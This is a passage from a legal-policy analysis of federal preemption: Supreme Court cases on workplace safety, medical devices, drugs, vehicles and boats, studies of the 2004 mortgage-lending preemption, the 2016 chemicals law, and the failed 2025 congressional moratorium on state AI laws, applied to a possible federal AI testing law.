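The Supreme Court ruled for the companies by five votes to four. The federal workplace statute had no clause that plainly barred state rules, but a state that wanted to regulate a hazard already covered by a federal standard could submit a plan to the Secretary of Labor. The Secretary would approve the plan if it met certain conditions, including that it protect workers at least as well as the federal rules. Illinois had no approved plan. Four justices inferred that Congress wanted one set of rules for each hazard, and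 that a state acting without approval would obstruct this. Justice Kennedy cast the fifth vote but thought the statute expressly barred states from acting without approval. The four dissenters read the procedure as a way for a state to replace federal rules, and saw no sign that a state also needed approval to add to them.

Illinois also argued that its acts protected the general public, whom the federal workplace law did not cover. The Court rejected this argument, holding that a state law with two purposes is still preempted if it directly and substantially regulates worker safety, although laws that apply to everyone, such as fire codes, generally are not. This holding is hard to reconcile with the generous treatment of California's economic purpose nine years earlier. The main opinion said that the earlier ruling had also considered the law's effects, and that a state could not avoid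 preemption just by naming another purpose.

Illinois lost because Congress had let states set their own rules through an approved plan, and Illinois had not used that process. A state with an approved plan could have had its own licences. The ruling did not depend on how demanding the federal training standards were.

### Medical devices: 20 hours of review or 1,200

The Medical Device Amendments of 1976 expressly bar states from imposing any requirement on a device that is "different from, or in addition to" a federal requirement. The Supreme Court decided twice whether that wording blocked lawsuits by injured patients, and it reached opposite results depending on how the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had let the device onto the market.

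Lora Lohr needed emergency surgery when her pacemaker failed in 1990. The FDA had cleared its Medtronic wire through the 510(k) process, in which the agency checks only whether a new device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court held unanimously that Lohr could sue over the design, and a majority of five also allowed her manufacturing and labelling claims. The FDA had never required the wire to have a particular design, only that it resemble older ones, so there was no federal design requirement that a jury's verdict could contradict. The agency's labelling and manufacturing rules applied to devices in general, and the majority thought them too broad to displace the state's equally general duties of care.

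Charles Riegel was injured in 1996 when a Medtronic balloon catheter burst during surgery. His doctor had inflated it to 10 atmospheres, above its rated limit of 8. This device had gone through premarket approval, in which the FDA examines the evidence for a specific product and decides whether there is reasonable assurance that it is safe and effective. After approval, the maker needs the agency's permission to change the design or label in ways that affect safety. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Court held 8–1 that the same clause barred the suit. The majority reasoned that a jury's demand for a safer catheter could result in a less effective one, and that the FDA had already weighed safety against effectiveness.

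| | 510(k) clearance | Premarket approval |
|---|---|---|
| Average FDA review time cited by the Court | 20 hours | 1,200 hours |
| What the FDA decides | Whether the device is equivalent to one on the market | Whether this device is safe and effective |
| Devices authorised in 2005 | 3,148 | 32 |
| State claims that the design was unsafe | Allowed in *Lohr* | Barred in *Riegel* |

One review took 60 times as many hours as the other, but the Court treated the hours as evidence of what the FDA had decided, not as a test. Even after full approval, a state may let patients sue over a breach of the federal requirements. Justice Ginsburg, the lone dissenter in *Riegel*, argued that Congress had passed the 1976 law to protect patients from dangerous devices and had given no sign that it meant to take away their only means of compensation.

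A long federal review does not by itself displace state law. Diana Levine lost an arm because of a drug injection, and a Vermont jury found the drug's label inadequate. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court upheld the verdict six to three, although the FDA had approved both the drug and the label. The Court reasoned that Congress had written no express preemption clause for prescription drugs and that the company could have strengthened its warning without waiting for permission. The FDA had said in the preamble to a 2006 rule that its approvals displaced suits like Levine's. The majority gave that statement no weight, partly because the agency had not first let the states or the public comment on it.

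### Airbags, propellers and seat belts

In the device cases, the companies relied on something the government had approved, but a company can also rely on the government's choice not to require something. Three rulings on vehicles and boats address that second argument. They matter most for a testing law because there is a great deal such a law would not require.

Alexis Geier was badly hurt when she crashed a 1987 Honda Accord into a tree. The car had seat belts but no airbag, and she sued Honda for leaving it out. A federal standard required carmakers to fit some of their 1987 cars with "passive restraints", devices that protect people without any action on their part, and let them choose between airbags and automatic belts. In *Geier v. American Honda Motor Co.* (2000), five U.S. Supreme Court justices held that her suit would conflict with the standard.

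The majority relied on the Transportation Department's reasons for offering a choice. When the department wrote the standard in 1984, it considered and rejected requiring airbags in every car. Airbags were expensive and could injure people sitting out of position, especially children. Drivers had also objected strongly in the 1970s to cars that would not start until they buckled up, and the department feared another backlash. It wanted a mix of devices phased in over several years so that it could compare them and makers could improve them. A state-law duty to install airbags would have prevented that mix. The U.S. Supreme Court (2000) also held that the statute's savings clause placed no "special burden" on Honda's argument.

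Justice Stevens and three colleagues thought the standard was only a minimum. Honda could have put an airbag in every car without violating it. They also objected that the majority had found a federal policy against such suits in the department's commentary and its later arguments in court, although the standard itself contained no such policy.

The U.S. Supreme Court decided *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* two years later, in 2002. Jeanne Sprietsma had fallen from a motorboat in 1995 and died when the propeller struck her. Her husband sued the maker of the outboard motor, which had no propeller guard. The Coast Guard, which sets federal boat standards, had studied propeller guards for 18 months and decided in 1990 to take "no regulatory action". The Illinois Supreme Court treated this decision as a ruling that nobody should require guards.

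The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. It accepted that a federal decision to leave an area unregulated can displace state law as fully as a regulation can, but found that the Coast Guard had made no such decision. The Coast Guard had explained in its letter that the accident data did not meet the statute's strict criteria for a new rule, that no guard suited every boat, and that refitting millions of boats would be expensive. It had not rejected guards as unsafe or concluded that states should not regulate them. In the justices' view, its choice not to issue a rule left the law on propeller guards unchanged, so a jury could find that this motor should have had one.

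The company also argued that the boat statute as a whole left no room for state claims. The Court replied that the Coast Guard had no duty to regulate every aspect of boat design or to certify every boat, and that the industry's interest in uniform rules was real but "not unyielding".

*Sprietsma* helps state legislatures less than it helps injured people. The boat statute expressly bars any state "law or regulation" on boat safety that is not identical to a federal one, and the Court left open whether this wording displaces state statutes even where no federal standard exists. The Transportation Secretary had feared that it would. The day after the President signed the statute in 1971, the Secretary exempted every existing state boat-safety law from the bar because no federal rules yet existed to replace them. The exemption prevented a regulatory gap like the one that followed the displacement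 of Vermont's food-labelling law 45 years later.

After *Geier*, carmakers could argue that any federal standard with options reflected a federal policy of letting them choose, and so could block lawsuits. Thanh Williamson died in a crash while wearing a lap belt in the rear aisle seat of a Mazda minivan. Two members of her family, who had lap-and-shoulder belts, survived. The federal standard let carmakers install either type of belt in that seat, and the California courts, relying on *Geier*, dismissed the family's claim that Mazda should have installed a lap-and-shoulder belt there.

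In *Williamson v. Mazda Motor* (2011), the U.S. Supreme Court, without dissent, reversed lower-court rulings that federal law displaced a state claim. The Transportation Department had again given carmakers a choice, this time between lap belts and lap-and-shoulder belts for the aisle seat. It believed lap-and-shoulder belts would be safer, was not worried about public acceptance, and was not trying to encourage a mix. It left them optional mainly because it thought requiring them would not be worth the cost. Agencies weigh costs whenever they write a safety rule, so if that alone were enough to displace state law, nearly every federal minimum would also become the most a state could require.

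Declining to regulate is therefore different from choosing to leave options open. The Coast Guard declined to regulate because it lacked the evidence for a rule. In 1984 the Transportation Department concluded that people would be safer if makers kept several options, and it wrote a standard to keep those options open. *Williamson* falls between these cases. The department had deliberately allowed an option, but keeping it open served no larger federal purpose that a lawsuit could frustrate.

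The line between federal action that displaces state law and action that doesn't is not very stable, because it depends on the reasons an agency wrote down, and an agency usually has several. Cost appears in all three decisions. If the Coast Guard had explained its reasons slightly differently, its point that no single propeller guard suited every boat could have become a policy of letting manufacturers experiment.

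### Applying the rulings to a testing law without approval power

No court has ruled on an AI testing law, so applying these cases to one is inference. Light federal review has often left states free to demand more, but a federal body may displace state requirements if it presents its decision not to require more as a deliberate safety policy.

If Congress required developers to let federal experts test their models but included no preemption clause, most state safety duties would probably survive. Testers who could not block a release would have less authority than the FDA has under 510(k), which lets it refuse clearance. In reporting on a model's dangerous capabilities, they would not be deciding that the model is safe enough to sell or requiring the developer to build it in a particular way, so a state rule on safeguards would not contradict any federal decision. Access to models would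 also fall short of the comprehensive federal control that displaced Minnesota's radiation limits.

State rules about testing itself would be more vulnerable to preemption. A developer might argue that a state would interfere with the federal programme by demanding the same access as federal testers, or by requiring publication of results they keep secret. That argument would be strongest where the tests involve classified information.

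If Congress added a clause barring state requirements "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones, states could still rely on *Lohr* to argue that some of their laws survive. The federal requirement would be to provide access, and a state could argue that a duty to install safeguards concerns a different subject. *Durnell*, the 2026 weedkiller case, does not necessarily defeat this argument, because the Environmental Protection Agency had approved the label at issue and its role was closer to the FDA's in *Riegel*. But the argument depends on the clause being tied to federal requirements, and it would fail against a bar on all state AI safety laws.

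After *Gade*, the hazardous-waste case, a provision that looks like a concession to states could restrict them. If a bill let states regulate AI models with a federal official's approval, a court could infer that they may not act without it, even if the statute had no express bar. A federal scheme with no licences of its own could then displace a state licence. Drafters who want to avoid this would have to write that the approval procedure is optional.

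The reach of *Geier* is the hardest to predict. The Transportation Department could have required airbags and chose not to. An agency that may only test models cannot require safeguards, so it would be strange to treat the lack of a requirement as its policy. But Congress could make the choice itself. If the statute declared that developers should decide when to release a model because a variety of approaches would make AI safer, a developer could argue that a state power to delay releases defeats that purpose. A state would respond by citing *Pacific Gas & Electric*, in which the Court held that Congress wanted to promote nuclear power, but not at all costs.

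The wording of the testers' reports could matter too. A letter saying the tests found too little evidence to recommend a delay would resemble the Coast Guard's letter on propellers, and would probably leave states' powers unchanged. A formal finding that delay would endanger the public, for example by letting a rival country take the lead, would look more like the airbag standard, so developers would have good reason to ask for one.

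The federal government's position in court may also matter a good deal. It argued that federal policy barred the lawsuit in *Geier* but not those in *Sprietsma* and *Williamson*, and the Supreme Court reached the result it sought each time. An administration that opposed state AI laws would probably side with developers. *Wyeth* limits how much that would help them, because the Court refused to defer to an agency's bare assertion that its work displaced state law. But it said it would give some weight to an agency's explanation of how a state rule interferes with a federal programme, depending on how thorough, consistent and persuasive the explanation was.

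## Bank lending and chemicals: the measured effect of a federal ceiling, and two later compromises, 2004–2016

In January 2004 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the Treasury bureau that charters and oversees national banks, exempted those banks from most state rules on mortgage lending. Congress did not vote on the change. Other lenders still had to obey the state rules, and many states had no strict rules to begin with. Economists could therefore compare loans that lost state protection with similar loans that kept it or never had it. A nationwide override, such as the ones on cigarette warnings and food labels, leaves no such comparison group.

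### Georgia's law and the 2004 rule

In 1994, Congress set a floor for mortgage lending with the Home Ownership and Equity Protection Act, which restricted the terms of loans with very high interest rates or fees. Its thresholds were so high that it covered only about 1% of subprime home loans (loans to borrowers with weak credit). States then went further. North Carolina passed the first comprehensive state law against predatory lending in 1999, and by January 2007, 20 states and the District of Columbia had such laws (Di Maggio, Kermani and Korgaonkar, *Deregulation, Competition and the Race to the Bottom*, 2015). The laws typically limited fees and prepayment penalties, which charge a borrower for paying off a loan early, and many required lenders to consider whether a borrower could repay.

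Georgia's version took effect in October 2002. It let borrowers sue whoever had bought their loan, in some cases with no cap on damages. Lenders sell many of their mortgages to investors, so the law exposed those investors to lawsuits. In January 2003 the rating agency Standard & Poor's stopped rating securities that contained loans covered by the act. Georgia's legislature limited the buyers' liability that March, and Standard & Poor's resumed its ratings.

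In August 2003 the OCC nonetheless declared that Georgia's act did not apply to National City Bank or its subsidiaries, including the subprime lender First Franklin. Five months later it issued a general rule, *Bank Activities and Operations; Real Estate Lending and Appraisals* (2004), under which state laws did not apply to national banks if they would "obstruct, impair, or condition" the banks' federal powers. State law on contracts, torts, crime and zoning generally still applied. The same day, the OCC issued a second rule in which, according to the Congressional Research Service, it claimed exclusive oversight of national banks, so state officials could not inspect them either.

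The OCC argued for uniform rules because credit markets had become national and forty million Americans moved house each year. Some lenders had left Georgia, and one bank reported needing 250 programming days to adapt a single computer system to the lending laws of three states and the District of Columbia.

In place of the state laws, the rule barred national banks from making consumer loans based mainly on what the house would fetch in foreclosure, without regard to the borrower's ability to repay, and from engaging in unfair or deceptive practices. The OCC thought this was enough because it saw little evidence of predatory lending by national banks. But it conceded that it had no authority to define particular practices as unfair by regulation, which is much of what the state laws did.

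The exemption extended to mortgage companies owned by national banks. Wachovia Mortgage, a North Carolina corporation, gave up its Michigan registration after Wachovia Bank made it a subsidiary in 2003. Michigan's banking commissioner, Linda Watters, told it to stop lending there. In *Watters v. Wachovia Bank* (2007), the Supreme Court ruled 5–3 for the bank. The majority reasoned that a national bank may lend through a subsidiary on the same terms as it lends directly, free of state licensing and inspection. It relied on the banking statute and did not decide how much weight the OCC's regulation deserved. The dissenters objected that Congress had never exempted state-chartered companies.

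*Watters* confirmed that a mortgage company could escape state supervision by selling itself to a national bank.

### The effect on mortgage defaults

Ding, Quercia and colleagues (2010), in *The Preemption Effect*, studied about 1.1 million mortgages made between 2002 and 2006 that lenders had packaged and sold to private investors. They counted a loan as a default if the borrower fell at least 90 days behind between December 2006 and December 2008. They compared national banks with independent mortgage companies, which had to follow state law throughout. Any worsening in those companies' loans after 2004 was presumably due to the housing boom, so only the additional worsening at national banks could be due to preemption.

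For each type of lender in states with strong laws, they calculated an odds ratio *R*. This is the odds of default on its loans divided by the odds on national banks' loans in states without strong laws, after adjusting for credit scores, house prices, unemployment and other risks. The effect of preemption is

(*R* after ÷ *R* before, for national banks) ÷ (*R* after ÷ *R* before, for independent companies).

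A value above 1 means national banks' loans worsened more than the comparison group's. For fixed-rate refinancings, the national banks' ratio rose from 0.653 before the rule to 0.786 for loans made in 2005–06, an increase of 20%. The independent companies' ratio barely changed, from 1.001 to 1.003, so the estimated effect is 1.20.

| Type of loan | Effect on loans made in 2004 | Effect on loans made in 2005–06 |
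|---|---|---|
| Fixed-rate refinancing | 1.199 | 1.201 |
| Adjustable-rate refinancing | 1.012 | 0.998 |
| Fixed-rate purchase | 1.023 | 0.901 |
| Adjustable-rate purchase | 0.766 | 0.691 |

Only fixed-rate refinancings, 17% of the sample, show a clear increase in defaults. In states with strong laws, 8.7% of national banks' 2005–06 loans of this type defaulted. At that rate, 20% higher odds of default mean a little over one extra default per hundred loans.

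The results for home-purchase loans fit poorly with the study's argument. Ding and colleagues point out that state laws dealt mainly with refinancing, which would explain why preemption did no harm to purchase loans, but not why national banks' adjustable-rate purchase loans did so much better than the comparison group's. The report also gives no margin of error for the preemption effect itself, only for the odds ratios used to calculate it.

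The later journal article, *The Impact of Federal Preemption of State Antipredatory Lending Laws* (Ding, Quercia and colleagues, 2012), again found that default risk rose more among exempted loans. But it described the result as most robust for adjustable-rate refinancings, a category that had shown almost no effect in the 2010 report. The direction of the effect was the same in both publications, but the evidence for any particular size is weak.

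The sample also leaves out mortgages that lenders kept, and any loan that borrowers had paid off or lenders had foreclosed on before December 2006. Nearly a quarter of the loans in the wider data came from California.

### The effect on risky loan terms

Lenders choose a loan's terms on the day they make it, so changes in terms are easier to connect to the rule than defaults several years later. Di Maggio and colleagues used close to 7 million securitised loans, about half of them from states with strong laws. Within those states, they compared national banks with other lenders in the same county and month, before and after the rule. This comparison removes the effects of anything that affected all lenders in a county equally, such as a local jump in house prices. They also ran a version that added states without strong laws as a second comparison group.

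The 2015 draft by Di Maggio, Kermani and Korgaonkar found that the rule raised the chance that a national bank's loan carried a prepayment penalty by about 14 percentage points. About 30% of all the loans had one. National banks also began lending to riskier borrowers, whose credit scores were about 40 points lower on average. However, the banks made slightly fewer interest-only loans, which are also risky. The published version, *Partial deregulation and competition* (2019), compares national banks in states with strong laws to national banks elsewhere, and again reports a significant increase in prepayment penalties.

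They also found that the rule changed the behaviour of lenders it did not cover. Where national banks had a large share of the local market, their competitors began offering more loans with risky features that state law had not restricted, such as payments that started low and rose later. They estimate in the draft that these competitors' loans became about 3.5% more likely to default. The ceiling therefore weakened protection for customers of companies it did not apply to, although the state laws covering those customers had not changed.

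Given this finding, the default study by Ding and colleagues may have underestimated the harm. If national banks pushed independent companies into riskier lending, the comparison group got worse partly because of preemption. The same pressure might also explain some of the odd results on purchase loans, though neither study tests that.

Neither study shows whether borrowers were worse off overall. Several earlier papers that Di Maggio and colleagues review found that strict state laws reduced subprime lending. Some people who got loans because of the 2004 rule presumably repaid them and were glad to have them, a benefit that default rates don't measure.

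### Lenders that the rule did not cover

Defenders of preemption reply, with good evidence, that much of the worst lending came from firms that still had to obey state law. Before the rule, state attorneys general had told a court that abuses were "largely confined" to subprime lending and to companies that did not take deposits. In states with strong laws, 29% of the independent companies' adjustable-rate refinancings from 2005–06 defaulted, compared with 18% of the national banks'. In 2004, lenders with a federal exemption made only 16% of the high-cost loans in those states. That figure includes loans from savings institutions, which another agency had exempted in 1996.

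Di Maggio and colleagues attribute roughly 10% of the increase in predatory loan features to preemption. It was not the main cause of the foreclosure crisis, and they do not claim it was. The independent companies' record also suggests that the state laws were far from sufficient.

The reply is weaker against the narrower claim that exempt lenders behaved worse than they otherwise would have. Both studies use lenders outside the rule as a comparison group, so they already account for those lenders' bad loans. The exempt share of high-cost loans in those states had also grown to 46% by 2007, after national banks bought independent mortgage companies and JPMorgan and HSBC switched to national charters.

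### Dodd-Frank narrows the exemption

Congress responded in the Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010. The OCC had argued that the Supreme Court's many phrases for a conflict with banking law, such as "hamper", "impair" and "interfere with", all meant much the same, but Congress chose one of them. Under the Act, a state consumer finance law is preempted if it discriminates against national banks, if another federal statute overrides it, or if it "prevents or significantly interferes with" a national bank's powers. Congress took that last test from *Barnett Bank v. Nelson* (1996), in which the Court struck down a Florida law that stopped national banks from selling insurance in small towns.

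The Act also made it harder for the OCC to repeat what it did in 2004. The agency must now examine state laws case by case, support each finding with substantial evidence, and review its decisions every five years. Bank-owned mortgage companies lost their exemption, which reversed the result in *Watters*.

Courts have had trouble applying the word "significantly." New York requires banks to pay at least 2% interest on escrow accounts, where borrowers deposit money in advance for property taxes and insurance. Alex Cantero sued Bank of America for paying nothing. A federal appeals court held that federal law displaced the New York rule because the rule was an attempt to control a federal banking power, however small the burden. In *Cantero v. Bank of America* (May 2024), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected that reasoning. It told the lower court to judge how much the state law interferes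 with banks by comparing it with the laws in the Court's earlier cases. It did not decide whether New York's law survives.

Nearly fourteen years after Congress adopted the standard, a bank still could not be sure whether it owed a customer 2% interest. An AI law that displaced only state rules that "significantly interfere" with developers would preserve more state authority than a flat ban, but it would probably leave states and developers with the same uncertainty for years.

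### The chemicals law pauses state action

Congress tried a different compromise for toxic chemicals in June 2016. Under the 1976 statute, the Environmental Protection Agency had restricted only a handful of chemicals already on the market, and states had begun banning some chemicals themselves. The new law, named after Senator Frank Lautenberg, required the agency to evaluate existing chemicals and gave it stronger powers to restrict them. In return, manufacturers got limits on new state restrictions. Those limits depend on how far the federal work on a chemical has gone.

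| Stage of federal work on a high-priority chemical | May a state impose a new restriction? |
|---|---|
| Before EPA publishes the scope of its evaluation | Yes |
| From then until EPA finishes or misses its deadline | No, unless the state gets a waiver |
| After EPA finds no unreasonable risk | No, for the uses and risks it evaluated |
| After EPA finds an unreasonable risk, until its own rule takes effect | Yes |
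| After EPA's rule takes effect | No, within the same scope, unless EPA grants a waiver |

EPA has three years from the start of an evaluation to finish it, plus a possible six-month extension. The pause on state action ends when the deadline passes, so the agency cannot block states indefinitely by working slowly. EPA designated its first twenty high-priority chemicals in December 2019 and had finished none of the evaluations by June 2023, when even the extended deadline ran out. States could then act again.

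The law preserves restrictions that states adopted before April 22, 2016, and any action a state takes under a law that was in force on August 31, 2003. The second exception protects California's Proposition 65, a 1986 measure that requires warnings about chemicals that cause cancer or birth defects. States may also generally keep their own reporting and monitoring requirements, unless these duplicate federal ones.

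During the pause, EPA must grant a waiver if the state's concern rests on peer-reviewed science and its rule would neither unduly burden interstate commerce nor cause a violation of federal law. EPA must also grant one if the state acted within roughly 18 months of EPA starting to consider the chemical for priority. If EPA does not answer within 110 days, the state may go ahead. Once a federal decision has permanently displaced state law, waivers are harder to get because EPA may refuse them and the state must show compelling conditions.

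This is a much better bargain for states than an AI testing law that gives federal testers only access to models while broadly overriding state law. The permanent bar takes effect only after a federal agency has decided whether the chemical is dangerous, and the agency must restrict the chemical if it is. Federal AI testers without power over releases would have no comparable decision to make at the end of a pause. The pause would also need to be shorter, because developers often replace their models within months and a three-year pause could outlast the model under test.

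### Whether ceilings are riskier than floors

The mortgage history supports Buzbee's argument that ceilings stop states and juries from making up for a weak federal rule. Georgia's legislature made a serious mistake in a 2002 law and corrected most of it five months after the law took effect. Congress took more than six years to correct the OCC's rule, and did so only after a financial crisis. Part of the reason is that a government is likely to hear that a rule is too strict well before it learns that one is too weak. Lenders and investors complained about Georgia's law immediately, while borrowers with bad loans often did not default for years.

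The best reply is that a federal floor does nothing about state rules that are too strict. *Protecting Consumers from Consumer Protection*, an article published in response to *Watters* by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, defended federal control on roughly these lines and called the effects of state consumer laws on mortgage lending "pernicious". Georgia corrected its law because its own residents were losing access to loans. Legislators have much less reason to reconsider a law that mostly harms people in other states. Only Congress can then overrule them, and it may be as slow to remove a bad state rule as to repair a bad federal one.

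Supporters of floors accept part of this. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Scholar Authors Discuss Their Books on Preemption Part Two* allows that preemption makes sense where states impose conflicting physical requirements or where different rules destroy economies of scale, but calls such cases rare. A bank can write different mortgage contracts for Georgia and Alabama at a tolerable cost, so mortgages are not one of these cases. An AI developer can't sensibly train a separate model for each state, so conflicting state rules on how to build a model could justify uniformity. A duty to report an accident to one more state agency is closer to the mortgage contract, because the developer can comply without changing the model.

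## The 2025 attempts to halt state AI laws through Congress

In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, without offering a federal rule in their place. Even the cigarette and email laws had set a mild national rule when they cancelled stricter state ones. The nearest precedent is the Energy Department's "no-standard standards" for appliances, which a court threw out in 1985. The Senate rewrote the House proposal several times over the next six weeks and then dropped it.

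### The House ban

Representative Brett Guthrie, a Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, introduced the ban. He said the country needed it to resolve a patchwork of state rules, according to The Markup's *Congress Moves to Cut Off States' AI Regulations* (2025). It became section 43201(c) of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which contained most of President Trump's tax and spending plans. The House passed the bill 215 to 214 on May 22, as Sullivan reported in *A Federal AI Power Move... without a Real Preemption Clause* (2025).

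The ban covered any state or local law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce. The full text is in AGORA's database of AI legislation, under *One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 43201* (2025). The ban defined an automated decision system broadly enough to include a statistical formula whose score materially influences a human decision, so a credit score would probably have counted.

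States could still have enforced both provisions that carried criminal penalties and laws that helped companies adopt AI. Some supporters said the ban also spared generally applicable laws, which treat AI like anything else, but Weil (2025), in *The House Reconciliation Bill's AI Preemption Clearly Violates the Byrd Rule*, found no support for that in the text. A law qualified for the main exception only if it had the primary purpose and effect of promoting AI, imposed no special requirements on AI, and charged only reasonable fees. An ordinary consumer protection statute fails the first condition, so the exception would not have covered it, though a court might have held that such a statute doesn't regulate AI in the first place.

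The ban would have made Colorado's law on discrimination by AI systems and California's law on disclosing training data unenforceable. It would also have blocked enforcement of later laws, because it applied throughout the decade. Later in 2025, California enacted SB 53 and New York enacted the RAISE Act, both safety laws for frontier developers. The criminal exception would not have protected them, because they rely on civil penalties.

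### Reconciliation and the Byrd rule

House Republicans put the ban in a budget bill because it had little chance in the Senate otherwise. Ordinary bills need 60 votes there to end debate, and Republicans held 53 seats. The budget bill used reconciliation, a faster procedure for changing taxes and spending that limits debate and lets a bill pass by a simple majority.

The Byrd rule keeps policy unrelated to the budget out of reconciliation bills. The Congressional Research Service's *The Senate's Byrd Rule* (2025) lists six kinds of provision that violate the rule, and the ban risked falling under two of them. To avoid those two, a provision must change federal spending or revenue, or the "terms and conditions" under which the government spends or collects money, and its budgetary effect must be more than "merely incidental" to its policy effect. Any senator can object to a provision that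 fails either test, and waiving the rule takes 60 votes. In practice, the Senate parliamentarian, a nonpartisan adviser on procedure, hears arguments from both parties beforehand, and the majority normally drops whatever she advises against.

The House had attached its ban to $500 million for modernising the Commerce Department's computer systems. Weil thought it "strains credulity" to call a national halt to AI regulation a necessary condition of that spending. In 2021 the parliamentarian had advised against including a minimum wage increase in a budget bill, although the increase would have had large effects on the budget. A halt to state AI laws had a much weaker connection to the budget.

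Drafters can sometimes get around the rule by changing a provision's form. In 2015 the parliamentarian advised that Republicans could not use reconciliation to repeal the requirement that most Americans hold health insurance. Repealing it and a similar requirement for employers would have saved about $147 billion over ten years, but she considered the money secondary to the policy. Republicans then kept the requirement and cut the tax penalty for ignoring it to zero, which she allowed. The drafters of the Senate's AI provision tried something similar in 2025.

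### The Senate's funding condition

Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, released a new version of the House ban on June 5, 2025. According to TCAI's *New version of 10-year state AI law ban tied to broadband funding* (2025), which reproduces the text, it kept the ten-year term and most of the House's wording. But it made compliance a condition of money from BEAD, the $42.45 billion federal broadband grant programme. It also gave the programme another $500 million, which states could spend on broadband or AI infrastructure. The new version dropped the exception for criminal penalties, making it broader than the House ban in that respect.

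The parliamentarian, Elizabeth MacDonough, cleared the Senate approach later that month. Inside Global Tech's *Senate Parliamentarian Clears Revised State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Reconciliation Bill* (2025) called the decision a "surprise move". The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank that opposed the measure, argued that the June 5 draft still worked as a free-standing ban. On June 25 Cruz published a revision that renamed the ban a "temporary pause" and tied it more closely to the grants.

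The Senate Commerce Committee's *Chairman Cruz Releases Updated Budget Reconciliation Text* called the $500 million programme optional and said that participating states could keep "tech-neutral" laws, such as consumer protection laws. In a post quoted by the Center for American Progress, however, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department runs BEAD, said the bill would create "a single national standard for AI", although the bill contained no such standard.

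It was also unclear how much money a state would risk by regulating AI. The new $500 million was only 1.2% of the existing broadband programme. But Bullock and Arnold (2025) noted in *The AI Moratorium* that a separate clause let the Commerce Department take back grants from a state that broke the condition, and did not limit this to the new money. A state that accepted a small new grant and then enforced an AI law could therefore have lost its whole broadband allocation.

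Refusing the new money might not have protected a state from the AI condition. If the department withdrew an existing grant for another reason, such as poor performance, it could have attached the condition when it awarded the money again. An opponents' memo published by the Senate Commerce Committee gave the example of Utah, which had $317 million at stake. An equal split of the new money among the fifty states would have given each $10 million.

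Bullock and Arnold also thought that companies could probably have sued to enforce the pause. Under the text, no participating state "may enforce" an AI law, and courts have let airlines sue over similar language in the airline deregulation statute. For a state that took the money, the funding condition would then have worked much like the House ban. Their *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium* (2025) argued that letting companies sue broke the Byrd rule, because a right for outside companies to sue is not a term of a grant between Washington and a state.

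### The five-year compromise and the 99–1 vote

Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, objected that Cruz's language would undermine state laws on child safety and privacy. She also wanted to protect Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which gives performers rights against AI imitations of their voices. On June 29 she and Cruz agreed on a compromise that cut the pause to five years.

The U.S. Senate's *Support for Artificial Intelligence Under the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment Program* exempted generally applicable laws, such as those on deceptive business practices, child online safety, child sexual abuse material, and a person's name, image, voice or likeness. To be exempt, a law no longer needed to have helping AI as its primary purpose, but it had to deal with AI "without undue or disproportionate burden".

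That condition could have cancelled the exemptions. Arnold and Bullock (2025) observed in *The AI Moratorium* that a comma separated the condition from the list of examples, which suggested that it applied to all of them. The ELVIS Act falls almost entirely on AI companies, so a court could easily have found its burden disproportionate. At best, states would have had to defend these laws in court one at a time. A safety law for frontier developers was even less likely to survive, because it isn't generally applicable.

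| Version | Length | States it would have bound | Main state laws it would have spared |
|---|---|---|---|
| House, May 22 | Ten years | All | Provisions with criminal penalties; laws that help AI adoption |
| Senate, June 5 | Ten years | States in the BEAD programme | Laws that help AI adoption |
| Senate, June 25 | Ten years | States taking BEAD money with the new condition | "Tech-neutral" laws, in Cruz's account |
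| Blackburn–Cruz, June 29 | Five years | States taking the new BEAD money | Generally applicable laws that put no undue burden on AI |

Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a list of laws that she said even the compromise would stop. The committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing* lists laws requiring companies to tell customers when they are talking to a chatbot, the right in many states to opt out of automated profiling, civil laws on faked election videos, and a 1981 Arkansas rule on automatic telephone diallers. Cantwell was trying to defeat the measure, and some of her readings of it are strained, but its definitions were loose enough to make most of them arguable.

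Blackburn abandoned the compromise on June 30, about a day after it was reached. She told MeriTalk that until Congress passed its own protections for children and privacy, "we can't block states from making laws that protect their citizens" (*Senate Overwhelmingly Strikes AI Regulation Moratorium From Bill*).

Blackburn and Cantwell then proposed to delete the whole section. The Senate agreed 99 to 1 early on July 1, as the vote record in Bill Sponsor's *Senate Amendment 2814 to Senate Amendment 2360* (2025) shows. Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted to keep it. Senators removed the ten-year ban, according to Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025), and never voted on the five-year text.

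The margin overstates the opposition, because even Cruz voted to delete the moratorium once the deal had collapsed. With every Democrat opposed, four Republicans were enough to remove it, and Blackburn, Josh Hawley, Ron Johnson and Susan Collins had all objected to it or backed its removal. The other Republicans had little reason to vote for a provision that was going to fail. Trump signed the bill, without the moratorium, on July 4.

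### Whether Congress may simply forbid state regulation

If the House ban had passed, states would probably have challenged it under *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018). In that case, the Supreme Court sided with New Jersey, which had partly repealed its gambling ban despite a 1992 federal law barring most states from authorising sports gambling. The Congressional Research Service's *The Supreme Court Bets Against Commandeering* (2018) explains that the rule against Congress giving orders to state governments covers orders not to pass a law as well as orders to pass one. To preempt state law, Congress needs "a federal law that regulates the conduct of private actors", according to the opinion, as quoted by Above the Law.

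The text of the House ban regulated only states. An article in Just Security called it "likely unconstitutional" for Congress to decline to regulate AI while barring states from regulating it. Omer Tene, a lawyer at Goodwin, also saw a conflict with *Murphy*. He told Bracy, in *House Commerce Committee floats 10-year moratorium on state-level AI enforcement*, that earlier federal moratoriums had usually covered narrow technologies that were already federally regulated, such as commercial drones.

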